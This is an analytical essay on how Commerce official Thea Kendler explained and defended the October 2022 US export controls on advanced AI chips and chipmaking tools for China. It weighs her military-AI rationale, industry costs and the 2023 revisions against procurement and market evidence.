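# Thea Kendler's public defense of the October 2022 advanced computing export controls

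## Kendler's office and what the October 2022 rules restricted

On October 7, 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted China's access to the most powerful artificial intelligence chips, to supercomputer parts, and to the machines and know-how for making advanced chips in China. BIS writes and enforces US controls on dual-use exports, which are goods, software and technology with both civilian and military applications. Thea D. Rozman Kendler, then Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Export Administration, explained and defended the October 2022 rules over the next two years to exporters, a BIS advisory committee, a university audience and Congress.

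### Kendler's part in the rules

Kendler worked in the counsel's office of the Bureau of Industry and Security from 2004 to 2014, according to her official biography, the bureau's *Thea Kendler*. She then spent seven years at the Justice Department prosecuting export-control and espionage cases, including the case against the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, according to Mayer Brown's *Former Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Export Administration, Thea Kendler* (2025). The Senate unanimously confirmed her as assistant secretary of commerce for export administration on December 14, 2021, and she started work six days later, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) announced. In April 2025 she joined the law firm Mayer Brown as a partner and co-head of its export controls practice.

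An Under Secretary heads BIS, and by law two assistant secretaries serve under that post, as Crowell & Moring's *Presidential Nominees Join the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2022) explains. In 2022 Alan Estevez was Under Secretary and Matthew Axelrod ran enforcement. Kendler ran the regulatory side, whose staff identify sensitive technologies, design the controls and review license applications. She also chaired the committee that settles disputes between departments over those applications.

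Kendler's name and title close the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), so she was the official who issued the October 2022 rules. How much of them was her own work is harder to establish, since issuing the rules does not mean she chose the thresholds. In *Statement of Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (2023), her December testimony, she credited the chip parameters to "our technical experts". Mayer Brown describes her as the senior BIS official leading policy on all dual-use controls, but the firm was introducing her as a new partner and had reason to emphasize her role.

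Other officials were also publicly involved in the rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), ties them to a review of China policy that Estevez had announced to Congress in July. The broad aim came from the White House. In a speech that Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls on Semiconductor and Supercomputer Items* (2022) dates to September 16, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan called for "as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies. Kendler attributed the aim to Sullivan when she presented the rules on October 13, in her *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (2022). Commerce shares licensing decisions with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and, as Kendler later told senators, sets licensing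 policy jointly with them.

### How a US export control works

A company that wants to ship something abroad works through roughly these steps:

1. It establishes whether US export regulations reach the item at all. They cover US-origin goods and, in some cases, goods that a foreign company made abroad.
2. It checks the item against the Commerce Control List. Each entry sets technical parameters and a reason for control, and that reason together with the destination decides whether the company needs a license.
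3. It checks who will use the item, and for what. An item that could otherwise go freely may need a license if the buyer is on the Entity List, the BIS list of foreign parties that pose a security or foreign policy risk, or if the exporter knows of a restricted use.
4. It looks for an exception, for instance one for replacement parts.
5. If none applies, it files an application. BIS and the three partner departments look at the technology, the parties, the stated use and the risk of diversion to someone else. Under case-by-case review they weigh the application on its merits. Under a presumption of denial they refuse it unless there is a strong reason to grant it.

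License reviews for China were slow even before the new rules had much effect. Kendler testified that in 2022 the departments reviewed 5,064 applications for exports and reexports to China. They took about 90 days on average, compared with 43 for other destinations, and denied or returned about 26 percent. She cautioned that companies rarely apply for licenses they don't expect to get, so the refusal rate is a poor measure of strictness.

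The October 2022 rules changed nearly all of these steps. BIS issued them as an interim final rule, so the restrictions took effect first and the public could comment afterwards, until December 12. The rules came into force on three dates.

### October 7: chip factories and toolmakers

The controls on chipmaking applied at once. BIS added to the Commerce Control List certain manufacturing tools that, Kendler said, only the United States produced. It also required a license for any item under US jurisdiction, not only chipmaking tools, that an exporter knows will serve chip development or production at an advanced factory in China. A factory counts as advanced if it makes any of these:

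- logic chips, the kind that process data, with a non-planar transistor architecture or at a production node of 16/14 nanometers or less;
- DRAM, the working memory of computers, at 18 nanometers half-pitch or less;
- NAND flash, the storage memory, with 128 layers or more.

A node is the label for a generation of manufacturing technology, and smaller numbers mean newer generations. Non-planar transistors rise above the surface of the chip instead of lying flat on it. Under the regulation's logic threshold, a factory is covered if it makes non-planar transistors or if it produces chips at a node of 16 or 14 nanometers or below. Both the press release and Kendler's briefing described non-planar chips of 16 or 14 nanometers or below, as though a factory had to meet both conditions. These official summaries therefore leave out factories that make non-planar transistors at older nodes, which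 the regulation covers.

Exporters also needed a license to send chipmaking equipment, materials, software or technology on the control list to any Chinese chip factory if they did not know how advanced the factory was.

BIS treated each building as a separate facility when applying the control. Kendler explained this on November 2 in a second *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (2022) to the agency's Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee. If a building had one restricted production line and one unrestricted line, the control covered the whole building. It did not cover sites that only assemble, test or package finished chips.

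Another control covered any item under US jurisdiction that would help develop or produce chipmaking equipment, or parts for it, in China. Kendler told the committee that BIS meant to restrict domestic Chinese toolmakers, but that the control "as written" also covered foreign ones with plants in China. She left the distinction to licensing decisions and invited comments on the control's scope.

### October 12: US persons

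Five days later, BIS extended the factory controls from items to the activities of US persons. A "US person" is a US citizen, permanent resident or protected individual, a company organized under US law (including its foreign branches), or anyone in the United States. US persons now needed a license to ship, help ship, or service items for an advanced Chinese chip factory, even if the items were outside US jurisdiction. For example, an American engineer would need a license to maintain a foreign-made machine at such a factory.

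BIS relied on an existing power to restrict US persons' support for weapons of mass destruction or foreign military intelligence. That power generally applied only when the person knew about the forbidden use. BIS argued that China's military-civil fusion strategy, which removes barriers between civilian and military industry, had made such knowledge hard to obtain. It therefore gave public notice that supporting advanced chip production could contribute to weapons programs, and required a license for such support even when the person could not determine the end use.

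Kendler said that the control did not require a license for clerical work, such as arranging shipment or preparing financial records, unless the person doing it knew that a violation was taking place.

### October 21: chips, supercomputers and 28 listed parties

The chip control has two conditions, and a chip must meet both. Its connections to other chips, leaving aside ordinary working memory, must carry 600 gigabytes per second or more in total. Its processing power must also satisfy

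bit length × TOPS ≥ 4,800

where TOPS means trillions of operations per second and bit length is the size of the numbers in the calculation. At 16 bits the threshold is 300 TOPS, because 16 × 300 = 4,800. At 8 bits it is 600. Kendler's briefing figure of 300 TOPS at 16 bits therefore matches the regulation. BIS counted the highest speed that the manufacturer advertises, but not the extra speed some chips gain by skipping zeros in the data. Computers and components containing such a chip fell under the control too.

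Some companies already faced export restrictions before the new rule. BIS can tell an individual company by letter that certain exports need a license, and a questioner at the October 13 briefing noted that Nvidia and AMD had disclosed such letters. The letters affected Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips and AMD's MI250 and MI250X. Kendler would not comment on the letters and said the new rule now governed.

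The supercomputer control depended on how the items would be used. It covered chips and other specified items bound for a machine in China with a theoretical capacity of at least 100 petaflops at 64 bits, or 200 at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet, the volume of a cube about 35 feet on a side. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second.) The control applied to operating, maintaining and repairing such a machine as well as building it, and no license exception was available, not even the usual one for replacement parts.

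Kendler wrongly described this threshold as "in other words, exascale supercomputers". Exascale means 1,000 petaflops, which is ten times the threshold, so the rule also covered machines well below the class she named.

The third change concerned 28 Chinese parties that BIS had put on the Entity List between 2015 and 2021. They include the National University of Defense Technology, several national supercomputing centers, the chip designer Phytium and the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek. Exporters already needed a license to send them anything under US jurisdiction. The rule extended that jurisdiction to many more foreign-made goods. A committee of Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and, where appropriate, Treasury decides on Entity List entries. Modifying an entry takes a unanimous vote, so Kendler's office could not make this change alone.

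The Foreign Direct Product Rule extends US jurisdiction to a foreign-made item if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose major equipment is such a product. BIS wrote one new version for advanced chips bound for China and another for items bound for Chinese supercomputers, and extended an existing version to the 28 parties. BIS said it included the 28 parties because many supercomputer parts rely on US technology but nobody makes them in the United States, so an ordinary export control would miss them.

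In *Remarks of Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (2023), delivered at Stanford University, Kendler gave the example of advanced chips made in Taiwan, which are products of US tooling and software. She said this gave the United States "unique control" over them even before other governments joined in. The chip version of the rule also covered production technology that a Chinese company had developed, such as a design it sends to a foreign factory. BIS pointed to earlier cases in which chips designed by Chinese companies had ended up supporting China's military modernization.

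### Licensing policy as first issued

On October 13 Kendler said that under all the new controls, US-owned facilities and those of companies from allied countries would get case-by-case review, and everyone else would face a presumption of denial. In applying that presumption, she added, BIS would consider non-commercial uses, the risk of diversion and whether foreign suppliers could provide the same item.

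The Bureau of Industry and Security's text is stricter on the first point. It provided case-by-case review for semiconductor manufacturing items on the control list if they were going to US or partner-country companies in China. It made no such exception for advanced AI chips, so the rule as written subjected a US company's data center in China to the same presumption of denial as any other buyer.

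Kendler's description of the supply chain relief also differed from the regulation. A temporary general license, valid from October 21, 2022 to April 7, 2023, let companies from outside China and certain other countries keep sending controlled chips to those countries for steps such as assembly and testing, provided the final customer was elsewhere. Kendler said BIS would review applications case by case after the license expired. The regulation instead subjected those applications to the general policy for advanced chips, which presumed denial.

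BIS expected the whole package to generate about 1,700 additional license applications a year, about 1,600 of them for advanced chips and the computers containing them. The factory and US-person controls accounted for only a few dozen. Kendler has said that companies do not apply where they expect a refusal, so those low numbers do not show that the controls had little effect.

### Her main statements

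Kendler's public remarks on the rules repeat one another closely. The main occasions were:

- October 13, 2022: the public briefing for exporters, who had sent in more than 100 questions. The official notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Procedures for Access to the Public Briefing on Additional Export Controls* (2022), names Estevez as joint host.
- November 2, 2022: the remarks to the technical advisory committee.
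- May 31, 2023: testimony at a Senate Banking Committee hearing, which SIFMA's *Countering China* (2023) summarizes. She told senators that the United States was "not interested in decoupling" from China, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Enforcement of China Export Restrictions a Top Priority, Senate Hears* reports.
- After October 17, 2023: an explanation of the October 2023 update, which revised and widened the rules, in Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Thea Kendler Discusses the Oct 17th Rules*.
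- November 9, 2023: the speech at Stanford, at a conference on technology and geopolitics in East Asia.
- December 12, 2023: testimony to the oversight subcommittee of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, with her fullest written summary of the rules.
- July 25, 2024: testimony to the Senate Banking Committee. MeriTalk covered the hearing, and the official record, the Senate Banking Committee's *Advancing National Security Through Export Controls, Investment Security* (2026), fixes the date.

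## The argument from military AI

Kendler defended the October 2022 rules mainly on the ground that advanced chips would help China's military use artificial intelligence against the United States and its allies. She did not set the case out in steps, but her statements contain five premises:

1. China is developing military AI in the hope of surpassing the United States and its allies. Kendler (2023) stated this most plainly to the Senate Banking Committee on May 31.
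2. AI is dual-use. It can make military decisions, planning and logistics faster and more accurate, and it serves electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence and jamming. Kendler gave this list at the October 13, 2022 briefing and repeated it almost unchanged in 2023 and 2024.
3. Such AI depends on supercomputers and advanced chips. She said this at the same briefing.
4. Military-civil fusion makes it unreliable to separate civilian buyers from military ones, so the controls must cover the whole country. Kendler gave this reason to the technical advisory committee on November 2, 2022.
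5. Denying China the hardware will hold its military back. The 2022 statements imply this. In May 2023 she told senators that BIS was restricting key technologies to restrict military modernization, and that its actions were "already" having an impact.

The first four premises could be true and the fifth false, because a military can want and need a technology and get it despite export controls.

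### What China's military wants from AI

Good evidence supports the first premise as a claim about ambition. Gregory Allen, a former strategy director at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, reviewed Chinese plans and military writing for a congressional commission in April 2023. He reported in *China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies* that China's military leaders rank AI with mechanization and computerization as a revolution in warfare. Some Chinese thinkers hope to "leapfrog" the United States, which they expect to keep spending on aircraft carriers and stealth aircraft while cheaper autonomous systems make both vulnerable. Allen also cautioned that public Chinese sources on military AI often contain speculation, and that the military may deliberately exaggerate its progress.

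Procurement documents are a better guide than speeches to what China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), wants from AI. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The requests cover most of the uses on Kendler's list. PLA units wanted systems to support command decisions, algorithms for interfering with communications, and tools to detect and disrupt satellite signals. Many requests were for ways to find American naval forces on and under the sea. The PLA wants decision support partly because it doubts the judgment of its own officers.

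These documents confirm Kendler's claim about Chinese intentions, but they postdate her first statements, so they do not show what she knew in 2022. Most of the projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were experiments. Probasco and colleagues could not tell which projects produced anything the PLA later used.

### Which military uses need advanced chips

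An obvious objection to the third premise is that most weapons run on older chips. Missiles and drones do not carry data-center processors. Kendler came close to conceding this in another context when she told a House subcommittee on January 17 that many older and even recycled electronic parts are usable in Russia's weapons and in the drones that Iran makes for Russia (Kendler, 2024). The October 2022 rules did not target these older chips.

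The objection refutes any claim that China needs to put advanced chips inside most of its weapons. It does not refute Kendler's narrower point about *developing* weapons and AI systems. Advanced chips matter for that work because engineers train models and run simulations on large computers long before anything reaches the field.

Four months before the rules came out, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, examined how far the PLA relied on American chips for that work. In *Silicon Twist*, CSET reported finding 24 contracts for 97 individual AI chips among 66,000 Chinese military purchase records from 2020. American companies had designed nearly all of the chips. CSET found no public orders for high-end Chinese-designed AI chips.

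That supports Kendler's point about dependence, but 97 is a very small number, though public records surely miss many purchases. A laboratory that wants a few dozen chips can find a middleman far more easily than a company that wants a hundred thousand. If PLA demand consisted mostly of small orders, a national export control would be a poor way to stop it.

China's commercial AI companies are the stronger link between chips and the military. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (April 2026), McFaul and Bresnick described PLA requests for language models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek. One unit wanted a DeepSeek model for translation and flight path analysis. Others wanted DeepSeek models to help command groups of unmanned vehicles or to practice cyberattacks. Developers trained many of these models, including DeepSeek's, on American-designed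 chips. On this account, the chips Chinese companies buy for commercial work determine what the military can later adopt, even if it buys no chips itself.

Chips are also only one input to military AI. Allen pointed out that a model needs training data resembling the conditions in which it will work. Satellites photograph foreign forces every day in peacetime, so there are plenty of images for training a system to recognize them. A country at peace has far fewer chances to collect data for a robotic tank's targeting computer, and more computing power does little to fix that.

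### Military-civil fusion and the decision to cover all of China

Kendler explained in January 2024 that export controls usually try to stop military uses while allowing civilian trade. She argued that military-civil fusion defeats this approach in China. The strategy blurs the line between commercial companies and the defense industry, and the government can coerce companies that "have little choice but to comply". BIS therefore applied the thresholds to every buyer in China, whether or not it was on the Entity List.

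The point about coercion is the weaker of the two. Kania (2023), in *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, agreed that the Chinese state could force companies to hand over technology, but thought this unlikely to work as a system. Chinese policy relied mostly on incentives. She expected only a limited share of Chinese technology companies to work actively with the PLA in the near term, and called military-civil fusion uneven and aspirational, with more progress in emerging industries than in traditional defense. *Role of Military Civil Fusion* (2025) likewise finds that the strategy sped up modernization but ran into bureaucratic delays. Kania still regarded it as a critical part of China's rise as a military power.

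The claim about blurred lines has more support. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, published in 2025, covers 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. State-owned companies and research institutions with defense ties made up 11 of the 15 most frequent winners. But of the 338 organizations that won at least two contracts, close to three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership. These companies won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions. The great majority of these companies were not under US sanctions.

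CSET could not establish that the fusion strategy had caused this, but the cause hardly matters to an export control officer, because a list of known military buyers will miss an unlisted private supplier whether it is following national policy or seeking profit. In 2022 CSET had already judged that controls on particular end users were likely insufficient and suggested controls based on the technical features of chips, which is broadly what BIS adopted. CSET also warned that a complete embargo on chip exports to China would alienate partners and endanger the American chip industry. BIS did not impose a complete embargo and left less powerful chips uncontrolled.

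Kendler's fourth premise therefore holds, though on more modest grounds than she gave. Ordinary military contracting is enough to make buyer-by-buyer screening unreliable, even if most Chinese buyers do not serve the military, as Kania's testimony suggests.

### Surveillance as a separate ground

Kendler also defended the rules on non-military grounds. In October 2022 she said that advanced AI could support facial recognition systems used for human rights abuses and could spread disinformation. In November she told the advisory committee that China used new technology "systematically to silence dissent".

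China's use of AI for surveillance is better documented than its military use. Allen called domestic surveillance the country's most significant national security application of AI. In Xinjiang, where the government has cracked down on the mostly Muslim Uighur population, iFlytek has helped it identify people by voice since 2017, and SenseTime supplies facial recognition for surveillance footage. Probasco and colleagues found that PLA units have since asked for systems that recognize faces and gaits, and for tools that recover deleted data from phones.

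But iFlytek's work began three years before Nvidia started selling the A100, one of the chips covered by the October 2022 rules. China evidently built a very large surveillance system without such hardware. Kendler claimed that better computing could make the abuses "more widespread", which is plausible. But she did not name a surveillance use that required a chip above the threshold in either set of 2022 remarks, so this justification explains BIS's choice of threshold much less well than the military one does.

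### From the largest possible lead to "absolute capabilities"

Kendler's account of the controls' aim changed somewhat in the first year. In October 2022 she relayed the Sullivan doctrine of seeking "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced chips, rather than merely "relative" advantages.

On November 6, 2023, Kendler briefed exporters on the October 2023 update to the controls. Washington Tariff & Trade Letter published her remarks, edited for brevity. In them she discussed frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, for the first time in these statements. She wanted to limit China's access to "dangerous absolute capabilities" that future models might have, and to maintain "a relative AI advantage" for military and national security purposes.

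Kendler used "relative", the word that Sullivan's doctrine had rejected, but this was probably not a retreat. She said at the same briefing that the policy's intent had not changed, and the update tightened the controls. Sullivan had contrasted "relative" with the largest possible lead in 2022, while Kendler contrasted it with "absolute" in 2023. In a 2026 interview with the news outlet The Wire China, her former superior, Estevez, still described the goal as sustaining "as big a gap as we could".

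Maintaining a relative advantage over China and keeping it from dangerous absolute capabilities imply different tests of success. Under the 2022 doctrine, no lead is large enough. The United States can keep a relative advantage by improving its own models, even while China's improve too, but denying China dangerous capabilities is much harder. If a future model could help design a weapon and China were one year behind, the American lead would delay China's access to that ability by only a year.

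Kendler also acknowledged that, although the controls focused on individual chips, a developer could reach the same capabilities by networking many of them. The October 2022 rules had dealt with networking through the speed of each chip's connections and a separate control on supercomputers. BIS now asked industry for ways to put "hard limits on the number of chips in a network" and to prevent controlled chips from training large models for purposes such as weapons modeling.

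### The evidence she gave Congress

In May 2023 Kendler offered senators two signs that the controls were working. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's only maker of lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, had made no major advance since reaching 90 nanometers. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), the country's largest contract chipmaker, had removed 14-nanometer production from the services listed on its website. Kendler repeated this testimony nearly word for word to a House subcommittee on December 12.

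Neither sign was strong even in May. By Kendler's own account, SMEE's difficulties began before the controls and grew worse after BIS put the company on the Entity List in December 2022. Chinese factories also do not need Chinese lithography machines while they can run imported ones. SMIC may have taken the product off its website because it had stopped making it, or because it did not want to advertise it to American regulators.

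Between the two hearings, analysts took apart Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone and found a processor that SMIC had made with a 7-nanometer process, which is more advanced than the 14-nanometer limit BIS had set. In her December passage, Kendler did not mention the phone and still presented the website change as evidence of impact. This was misleading by then, because the controls, whatever else they had done to SMIC, had not kept it from producing chips beyond that limit.

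A better argument was available, based on the limits of SMIC's technology and output. In *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Allen (2025) testified that SMIC had been stuck at 7 nanometers for years and might stay there for years more. He attributed this to its lack of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which leading chipmakers use for their finest circuits. SMIC had reportedly ordered one in 2018, but the first Trump administration blocked such sales. Much of the credit for SMIC's plateau therefore belongs to a restriction that predates the October 2022 rules.

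### Chinese chips, computing capacity and models by 2026

Estimates of chip output in 2026 support Kendler's argument. In *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) cited estimates that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips that year, roughly 1 to 2 percent of the United States' 6.9 million or so. He put Nvidia's best chips at five to eight times the power of Huawei's best. Feith, a former National Security Council official, argues for tighter controls and took these figures from other researchers, but Chinese executives have also described a shortage of advanced chips. Allen quoted Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, as saying in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but "bans on shipments of advanced chips."

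China has more computing capacity than its own chip output would provide. Feith cited an estimate that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips through 2025. The middle estimate, about 660,000, would be a third of China's AI computing power. Chinese companies also rent time on restricted chips in other countries, and for a while they could legally buy versions that Nvidia had redesigned to fall below the thresholds.

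The gap between American and Chinese AI models is much smaller than the gap in chips. When The Wire China's interviewer suggested to Estevez in 2026 that Chinese companies were level with American ones by some metrics, and not years behind by any, he did not dispute it. He said BIS had never expected a huge gap, because China had good engineers and plenty of money. He thought the controls had slowed China down by forcing it to string together weaker chips, which used more power and cost more, and that their effect would fade with time. His claim is more modest than the one Kendler made to Congress, and it fits the evidence better.

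It is uncertain what would have happened without the controls, but Allen thought it possible, "perhaps even likely", that the first cluster of a million AI chips would have been built in China. He also warned against easy conclusions in either direction. China's progress in chips does not prove that controls backfired, because China also advanced quickly in solar cells and electric vehicles, where the United States imposed no export controls. Controls did strengthen China's desire for self-sufficiency, beginning with American action against the telecoms company ZTE in 2018, but that desire does not ensure that China can replace foreign equipment.

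### Effects on the military

All of this concerns China's AI industry, while Kendler's fifth premise is about its armed forces. Here the public evidence is much thinner.

The most detailed evidence again comes from procurement records. The corporate data company WireScreen analyzed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government records from 2019 to 2025. According to its report, *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the controls led to failed tenders, supplier shortages and greater use of shell companies, but did not cut off the military's access to advanced chips. The A100 appears in 177 records, more than any other chip, and the H100 in 58. The largest contract, worth about $55 million, was for a 474-node computing cluster at the National University of Defense Technology, which has been on the Entity List since 2015.

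WireScreen's title goes further than records of requests and contract awards allow, because they do not show that anything was delivered. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* notes that the records do not establish whether controlled chips reached the military. The records do show continued demand, which counts against a claim by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips. McFaul and Bresnick found a May 2025 request from a PLA laboratory for sixteen H100s, but they also found many requests that required domestic technology, and could not estimate how much American hardware the PLA uses.

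McFaul and Bresnick argue that slowing China's commercial AI labs will in time slow the PLA, because the PLA adopts their models. This is the best available case for Kendler's fifth premise, but it applies only to future models. The laboratory that wanted the H100s planned to run DeepSeek and Alibaba models that were already available, and chip controls cannot make those models unavailable. McFaul himself, discussing the range of technologies the PLA was buying, spoke of "our limited ability to really hammer or constrain China's military modernization", as quoted in CSET's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*.

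Even a lasting American lead in chips and models would not determine which military uses AI better. Allen gave the example of stealth aircraft. A Soviet physicist, Petr Ufimtsev, worked out some of the key science in 1962, nine years before an English translation appeared. But the United States had stealth aircraft in service by 1981, and the Soviet Union never did.

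## Her replies on cost, scope and economic motive

American chip companies quickly estimated their lost sales. In August 2022, after receiving its license letter, Nvidia told investors it could lose about $400 million in sales the next quarter. In October the chip equipment maker Applied Materials cut its quarterly forecast by about the same amount, and its competitor Lam Research expected to lose $2 billion to $2.5 billion in revenue in 2023. These companies wanted looser rules, but they can be sued for misleading investors, so their forecasts deserve more weight than ordinary lobbying claims.

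### Lost sales and supply chains

Kendler did not dispute the losses. At the October 13 briefing, she said that BIS had drawn the measures narrowly to have "the least possible impact on commercial activity" and avoid disrupting global supply chains. She pointed to case-by-case review for US- and allied-owned plants in China and to the six-month temporary general license. BIS also published an optional model certificate that suppliers could use to tell each other whether the Foreign Direct Product Rule covered an item. A company that received one still had to do its own checks.

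Kendler's reply addressed the worry that the rules would also disrupt foreign-owned plants in China and their suppliers. It did not restore sales of advanced chips or tools to Chinese customers, which the policy was meant to prevent. The reply was reasonable, but BIS soon had to go further. One exporter asked whether BIS would make such plants Validated End-Users, which can receive certain controlled items without individual licenses. Kendler answered that several companies already had that status and that case-by-case review "should be sufficient". A year later, at Stanford, she described new Validated End-User authorizations for the Chinese plants of Samsung and SK Hynix, and called them critical to the global semiconductor supply chain.

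Six months of temporary relief also proved too short. The October 2023 update created two new temporary licenses that ran to the end of 2025, according to Arnold & Porter's *Higher Fences and an Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). One gave US and allied toolmakers more time to find suppliers outside China for their less sensitive parts. For the controls on supplying advanced chip factories, BIS replaced case-by-case review of US and partner-country companies with a presumption of approval, which it also applied where a foreign product outside US jurisdiction could do the same job.

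The Semiconductor Industry Association, the main American trade group, was more worried about the long run. Its vice president for global policy, Mary Thornton, told a BIS advisory committee in December 2023 that Chinese toolmakers had won nearly half of Chinese chip factories' equipment tenders in the first half of that year. Export Compliance Daily's *Export Control Uncertainty Is at 'All Time High,' Chip Industry Official Says* reported that foreign customers were also designing American chips out of their products, sometimes because of a mere rumor of new controls. A count of tenders does not show their value, and China was promoting its own toolmakers long before 2022. Still, Kendler's relief measures lowered the cost of complying with the rules but did not address customers who wanted to avoid American technology altogether.

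### Complexity

Thornton also complained that the industry was still "struggling to understand" the first set of rules more than a year after it came out, and that BIS had written both sets on "irregular and compressed" schedules. She wanted BIS to publish future controls as proposals first, so that companies could point out unintended consequences before the rules took effect.

Kendler answered some of the more than 100 questions that exporters had sent in and promised written answers on a rolling basis. BIS posted the first set on October 28. Some of her replies settled the question. When an exporter asked how BIS defined artificial intelligence, she said that it didn't need to, because the control depended on the technical parameters of the chip. But she left other questions unresolved, telling a questioner who wanted undefined terms clarified to submit a comment. On November 2 Kendler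 said that BIS had no plans to issue specific guidance on the checks companies should make under the new factory and supercomputer controls, beyond a short list in the posted answers and its general advice on knowing one's customer.

Guidance of this sort helps people read a difficult rule but does little about mistakes in it, and this rule had some. BIS acknowledged in October 2023 that it had left out a license exception for temporary exports, such as sending an item for repair, by mistake. After public comments, it also replaced a confusing catch-all provision with separate entries on the control list. A proposed rule would probably have exposed both problems before they did any harm. But it would also have given Chinese buyers months to stockpile, which is a decent reason for issuing the October 2022 rule before taking comments but a weaker one for doing the same with an update the industry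 had expected.

### American staff

The limits on US persons caused the most immediate alarm. They made a worker's nationality a legal problem for the employer, even if the employer was a foreign company selling foreign machines. In October 2022, the Dutch lithography company ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China while it worked out which factories the rule covered.

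Much of the uncertainty came from the word "facilitate." Kendler had said at the briefing that a US person needed a license to facilitate certain shipments, which could have meant almost anyone in an office. The October 28 guidance, issued 16 days after the control took effect, narrowed this to people who authorize a shipment, deliver the items or service them. Besides clerical staff, it excluded employees who only carried out someone else's decision, unless they knew of a violation.

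That reassured accounting staff, but it did not help American engineers who repaired machines or foreign companies deciding whether to hire them. BIS took a year to fix the problem. In October 2023 it excluded individuals who worked for companies based in the United States or partner countries, unless a company based in China or another arms-embargoed country held a majority stake in the employer. At a briefing published by the newsletter Washington Tariff & Trade Letter (WTTL), Kendler explained that she wanted to ease the compliance burden and the "corresponding disincentive to employ US person individuals", which confirmed that the complaint had been right.

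The exclusion covers people, not companies. An American toolmaker is itself a US person, so it still needs a license to support an advanced Chinese factory, even with equipment made entirely abroad. Thornton objected that Japan and the Netherlands had no such restriction, which left American toolmakers at a disadvantage. The restriction also still applies to Americans who work for Chinese chip companies, as BIS intended.

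### How narrow the rules were

Kendler described the rules as narrow from the beginning. In 2022 she said they applied only to the most advanced chips and supercomputers, and at Stanford she spoke of a "scalpel approach". This was roughly true for chips, since the thresholds covered a handful of data-center products and excluded ordinary phones, laptops and most servers.

On November 2 she admitted that the clause against Chinese toolmakers also covered foreign ones in China, and BIS was relying on licensing officers to apply it more precisely than it was written. She also described 100 petaflops as "exascale", a term for machines ten times more powerful, which made the supercomputer control sound much narrower than it was. By November 2023 she was asking industry whether the definition of a supercomputer might increasingly cover commercial data centers.

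As computers improve, a fixed threshold that covers only the very best machines in one year will cover ordinary ones some years later. BIS can prevent this by raising the threshold, but its first major revision, in October 2023, broadened the controls instead. It covered more chips and more types of chipmaking tools, and extended license requirements to 43 countries to stop goods reaching China through third countries. Kendler maintained that the intent had not changed, but the rules were by then considerably broader than the ones she had first called narrow.

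### China's objection and the question of motive

On November 2, 2022, Kendler told the advisory committee that BIS had based the rule on national security and foreign policy, "not economic considerations". On December 12, China opened a dispute at the World Trade Organization (WTO) by requesting consultations, the first formal step. It argued that the United States was abusing export controls to protect its lead in technology, in breach of trade rules against discrimination and export restrictions. The United States replied that the WTO was not the place to judge national security. A government can invoke the WTO's security exception whatever its motives, so this reply did not answer the accusation. China has continued to make a version of this argument. In July 2026, when Congress moved to add chip controls to its annual defense bill, Beijing called the curbs a threat to global supply chains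 (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

The cost to American companies is some evidence for Kendler. A government that wanted commercial advantage would not normally start by forbidding its own companies to sell their best products in one of their largest markets. Thomas Howell, a trade lawyer who opposes extending the controls, likewise accepts in CSIS's *Export Controls* that the original ones addressed "certain narrow national security concerns". (CSIS is the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.)

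But Kendler went further at Stanford, where she said that restraining technological development and growth "is not our goal". This is hard to reconcile with the rules, because BIS had restricted parts for Chinese toolmakers to stop them from developing better tools. Kendler herself had also presented the aim as the largest possible lead in advanced chips. She could have defended a narrower claim, that the United States was restraining one industry for military reasons and had no wish to hold back the rest of China's economy. Her actual claim was too broad, and it made China's accusation easier to believe.

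### The A100, the A800 and the October 2023 update

Nvidia's A100 shows how the chip threshold worked and how a company could get around it. A chip needed a license only if it reached two limits, one on processing power and one on the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score under the October 2022 formula was 16 × 312 = 4,992, just above the limit of 4,800. It exchanged data at 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the second limit. Nvidia then made the A800, which had the same processing power but a connection speed of 400 gigabytes per second, and sold it in China legally.

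The slower connection mattered when a developer trained a model across many chips, but each chip could calculate as fast as before. In the October 2023 update BIS dropped connection speed as a criterion. It kept the processing score, now called total processing performance, and added performance density, which is that score divided by the area of the chip in square millimeters. A data-center chip now fell under the strictest control if it had either

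- total processing performance of at least 4,800, or
- total processing performance of at least 1,600 and performance density of at least 5.92.

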